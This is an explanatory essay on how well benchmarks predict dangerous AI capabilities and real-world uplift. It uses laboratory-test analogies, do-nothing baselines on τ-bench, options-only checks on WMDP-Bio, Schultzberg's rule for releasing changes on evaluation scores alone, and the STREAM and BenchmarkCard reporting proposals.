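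These predictions are less exact than the one for diluted blood, because no law relates a model's score to its test conditions. There also seems to be no published dangerous-capability test with a full dilution series, in which testers predict the score at each step and treat a mismatch as a sign of error.

### Taking the question away

A laboratory can find out how much an instrument reads when there is nothing to measure. *Preliminary laboratory analytical comparison of quantitative at-home urinary hormone monitoring systems* (2026) describes testing home monitors 20 times each on artificial urine without hormones. The *limit of blank* is the highest reading that a sample without the hormone should normally produce:

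limit of blank = average blank reading + 1.645 × standard deviation.

If blank readings follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall below this limit. A reading below it is no evidence that the hormone is present.

One check is to run an AI agent benchmark on a program that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such a program passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the scoring program passes any run that leaves the booking alone. On the retail tasks, doing nothing passes only 5 of 115, or about 4%. A score of 40% would therefore be good evidence of ability on the retail tasks but almost none on the airline tasks.

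Subtracting the blank score doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that recognises an impossible request has shown some skill. Requiring the agent to explain why it did nothing would be better.

For multiple-choice tests, the blank sample is the set of options without the question. This check found the 405 weak questions in WMDP-Bio, but it can also flag good ones. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the options from three general benchmarks, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on one, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three models. When a model tried to work out the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it got the answer right and 9% if it got the answer wrong. A model that can reconstruct a question and then answer it probably knows something about the subject.

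*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a stricter rule based on this finding. The rule flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. It might keep some of the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed. But it could fail to flag a question that a model has memorized from its training data, so it doesn't replace a check for contamination.

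### Looking for the condition itself

Ultrasound can show a pregnancy directly, though not in its first weeks, and can also show that the hormone test is wrong. *Diagnosis and Surgical Treatment of Hydatidiform Mole* advises doctors to suspect the hook effect when a scan suggests this abnormal growth but hCG is low, and to confirm it by diluting the sample. But direct evidence is useful only if people let it overrule the marker. When the scan of the 45-year-old woman found no pregnancy, her doctors kept looking for one outside the womb.

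The nearest equivalent in biology is a trial in which people use the model, such as Active Site's. A medical study shows how much such a trial can add to even a well-designed benchmark. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which AI models identified medical conditions from descriptions of symptoms. The researchers changed one feature of the test at a time.

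| Test conditions | Correct conditions identified |
|---|---|
| Complete descriptions written by doctors | 95% |
| Single messages written by patients | 83% |
| Conversations with patients | 64% |
| Real users, who make the final decision | 34% |

People with no AI model also reached about 34%. A more realistic benchmark could reproduce the first two drops, totaling 31 percentage points. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answers, which only an experiment with people can measure. The nearly even split between the first two drops and the last one comes from a single study, and the first two might have been different sizes if the researchers had made the changes in a different order. But any test of whether an amateur can use a model's advice would still include the final step, where people use the model's answers.

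### Why agreement with human judges is not enough

Since developers can't run a trial for every new model, they need to know when a change in score is a reliable sign of a change in the outcome. Software companies have an easier version of this problem. Before releasing a change to a product, they can score the new version on sample tasks or run an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out when the score is enough without an A/B test. Schultzberg works at Spotify, and the paper is about commercial products, not dangerous capabilities.

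Its main example is a customer support chatbot. An AI judge scores whether each reply solves the customer's problem. The outcome that matters is whether the problem stays solved for seven days without help from a human. Companies usually validate the judge by checking that it agrees with human reviewers. But a new version might write longer replies that the judge and the reviewers both rate higher and that customers don't finish reading. The judge would then agree perfectly with the reviewers and still be wrong about whether to release the new version.

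Agreement can also be high overall but differ between versions. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version and 87% from the new one, and correctly rejects 95% of bad replies from both. If the new version raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the share the judge marks as good will fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. Scoring more replies would make the company more confident that the new version is worse, when it is actually better.

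Showing that a benchmark ranks models in the right order doesn't help much either. Schultzberg describes two groups of product changes. Within each group, changes in score are unrelated to changes in the outcome, but one group has higher averages on both. Pooling the groups produces a squared correlation of 0.81 between score and outcome changes. A study that compared benchmark scores with uplift across models from 2023 to 2026 could find a similarly misleading correlation, because the later models are better at nearly everything.

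The company needs a proxy with what Buyse and colleagues called trial-level validity, with product changes in place of treatments. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can lack this validity even if it meets Prentice's criterion within every A/B test.

### A rule for releasing, testing or rejecting a change

Under Schultzberg's rule, a company estimates the chance that a new change will help users, based on past changes whose effects on both the score and users are known. For example, it might release the change without an A/B test if that chance is at least 90%, reject it if the chance is at most 10%, and run an A/B test otherwise.

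In the chatbot example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. The predicted effect on users is

0.05 + 0.093 × (change in score − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction. The table gives the results for five possible changes.

| Change in score | Predicted effect on problems solved | Chance that it fails to help | Decision |
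|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Reject |
| −2 points | −0.18 points | 80% | Test |
| +1 point | +0.10 points | 33% | Test |
| +3 points | +0.28 points | 9.6% | Release |
| +5 points | +0.47 points | 1.5% | Release |

Using the score alone, the company would release about 14% of changes and reject about 6%. The other 80% or so would still need an A/B test, even though the score in this example is a fairly good guide.

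Measurement noise can make a good guide look poor. In the example, the true effects on the score account for 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, a squared correlation of 0.6. But the company sees only estimates. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise in measuring them has a variance of 1, so 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, of the observed variation is real. For the effects on users, only half of it is. The observed squared correlation is therefore

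0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A company that knows how noisy its measurements are can subtract the noise and recover a figure close to 0.6. This works only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. They aren't independent if the company scores the same conversations it uses to measure the outcome, because an unusually easy batch of customers raises both measurements. In Schultzberg's simulations, the corrected figure was 0.98 when the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

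### How the rule hides its own failures

Once the company uses the rule to release or reject changes, it stops measuring the outcome for those changes. If high scores stop leading to satisfied customers, perhaps because developers have learned what the judge scores highly, the harm occurs among changes that nobody tests, and the remaining A/B tests may look normal.

In Schultzberg's simulation of this, 31% of the changes released after the relationship broke down failed to help, against a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96% of runs.

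AI developers have the same problem when they use low scores to decide which models need no further testing, because they learn less about the models they cleared than about the ones they already worried about. In a random audit, they would also run an expensive test on some of the models with low scores.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 pairs of headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. Changes in this rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks (a squared correlation of 0.023), even after correcting for noise. Under the rule, a headline could have skipped an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline had to be tested.

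This is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because a clear headline may give readers less reason to click, and Schultzberg knowingly chose the mismatch. But it does show that precise measurement can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, and that the rule defaults to testing when the evidence is poor.

### What would have to hold for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer wants to use benchmark scores to judge attempts to remove dangerous biological knowledge from its models. To apply Schultzberg's rule, it would need many past attempts, each with a measured change in both score and uplift. The next attempt would have to resemble them. The developer would also need to know how noisy both measurements were, make sure their errors were independent, and keep running some trials on versions judged safe from their scores.

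The most obvious obstacle is the number of cases needed. In simulations with 100 past changes and an error limit of 5%, one dataset in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. If each case needed its own trial at Active Site's cost of $1.9 million, 100 cases would cost $190 million and, at two trials a year, take 50 years.

Tests for dangerous capabilities also need a much lower error rate, because a 10% chance of releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon is unacceptable, even if the same chance of releasing a useless chatbot update is tolerable. Lowering the limit to 0.1% in the chatbot example would raise the required improvement from about 2.9 points to 7.2, and only about one change in 700 would qualify. These figures assume that effects follow a normal distribution, and that assumption matters most for rare, extreme results. In Schultzberg's simulations, when one change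 in five followed a different pattern that the calculation didn't account for, the error rate was 26% instead of the intended 10%.

Nobody can yet use the formula for dangerous capabilities. But developers could already follow the advice to avoid pooling very different models and to run random audits, because neither requires 100 cases.

### Trials twice a year

In the essay for METR, Righetti proposes a more modest kind of validation, in which a trial about twice a year would check the benchmarks. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost as much as Active Site's. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark cheaply, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which often happens within months.

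Companies could share the cost, or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Righetti also suggests that, if evidence were needed urgently, researchers could run one continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

The first objection is that the trials would produce too few results. Suppose each trial compared three models, giving six pairs of benchmark scores and uplift results a year. If the correlation among the six were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.95, which includes no relationship. After three years, with 18 pairs and the same correlation, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats related models as independent, and comparing models from different years would bring back the pooling problem. The trials would also need many more participants than Active Site's 153.

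Regular trials are still worth running because a single large disagreement between a trial and a benchmark would give developers reason to stop relying on that benchmark, just as one ultrasound can overrule an hCG reading. Developers would need many more comparisons to be confident that a benchmark will correctly predict the next model's effect.

The second objection is that trials are slow, and their results may not apply to models released a few months later. Quick tests could help if they showed which models most needed a trial. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals lists as open questions how well simple measures predict complex capabilities and whether the relationship changes as models grow. Righetti wants policymakers to consider trials alongside other evidence because participants may not use a model well.

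The third objection, which Righetti accepts, is about open-weight models. Nobody can reverse their release, so the trial would have to come first. Eight weeks of laboratory work is a long delay by the industry's standards, but a developer would need to do it only once per model.

### Saying what a test is for

A test can be good enough for one decision and useless for another, so its users need to know which decision it was designed for. Morse and colleagues recommend that the plan for a drug trial explain why it includes pregnancy tests and how the researchers will respond to positive and unclear results. Choosing the response in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

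McCaslin and colleagues ask for something similar in STREAM, their 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. For full marks, a developer must say what kind of attacker a test concerns, what scores would count as strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It must also report results under alternative test conditions, which would give readers something like a dilution series.

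The standard includes a model answer in which a developer registers in advance a threshold of 60%, the average score for science undergraduates. A score below the threshold is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it is present and calls for more tests. The developer also has to say what would prove its overall conclusion wrong and how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release. It can leave dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body that confirms having seen them.

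McCaslin and colleagues' standard assesses only reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. But better reporting makes the other checks possible, because outsiders can't tell whether a second test has different weaknesses unless they know how the first one worked.

Raman and colleagues propose a short *BenchmarkCard* that separates the facts about a test from a judgement about its use. The test's designers fill in the facts once, and anyone who wants to rely on the test adds whether each fact holds in their own situation. Below is a possible card for the Virology Capabilities Test when it is used to judge whether a model could help an amateur in a laboratory.

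| Question | The test | An amateur in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the problem? | An expert | The amateur, who may not know what matters |
| Is the necessary information there? | Yes, often with an image | Perhaps not, especially if the amateur doesn't send a photograph |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The amateur, who may reject good advice |
| What counts as success? | Choosing all the correct statements | An experiment that works |

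A high score on this test is poor evidence about amateurs because all four answers differ. The same score would be much better evidence about a trained virologist who wants a second opinion on a failed experiment, because the first two answers would nearly match.
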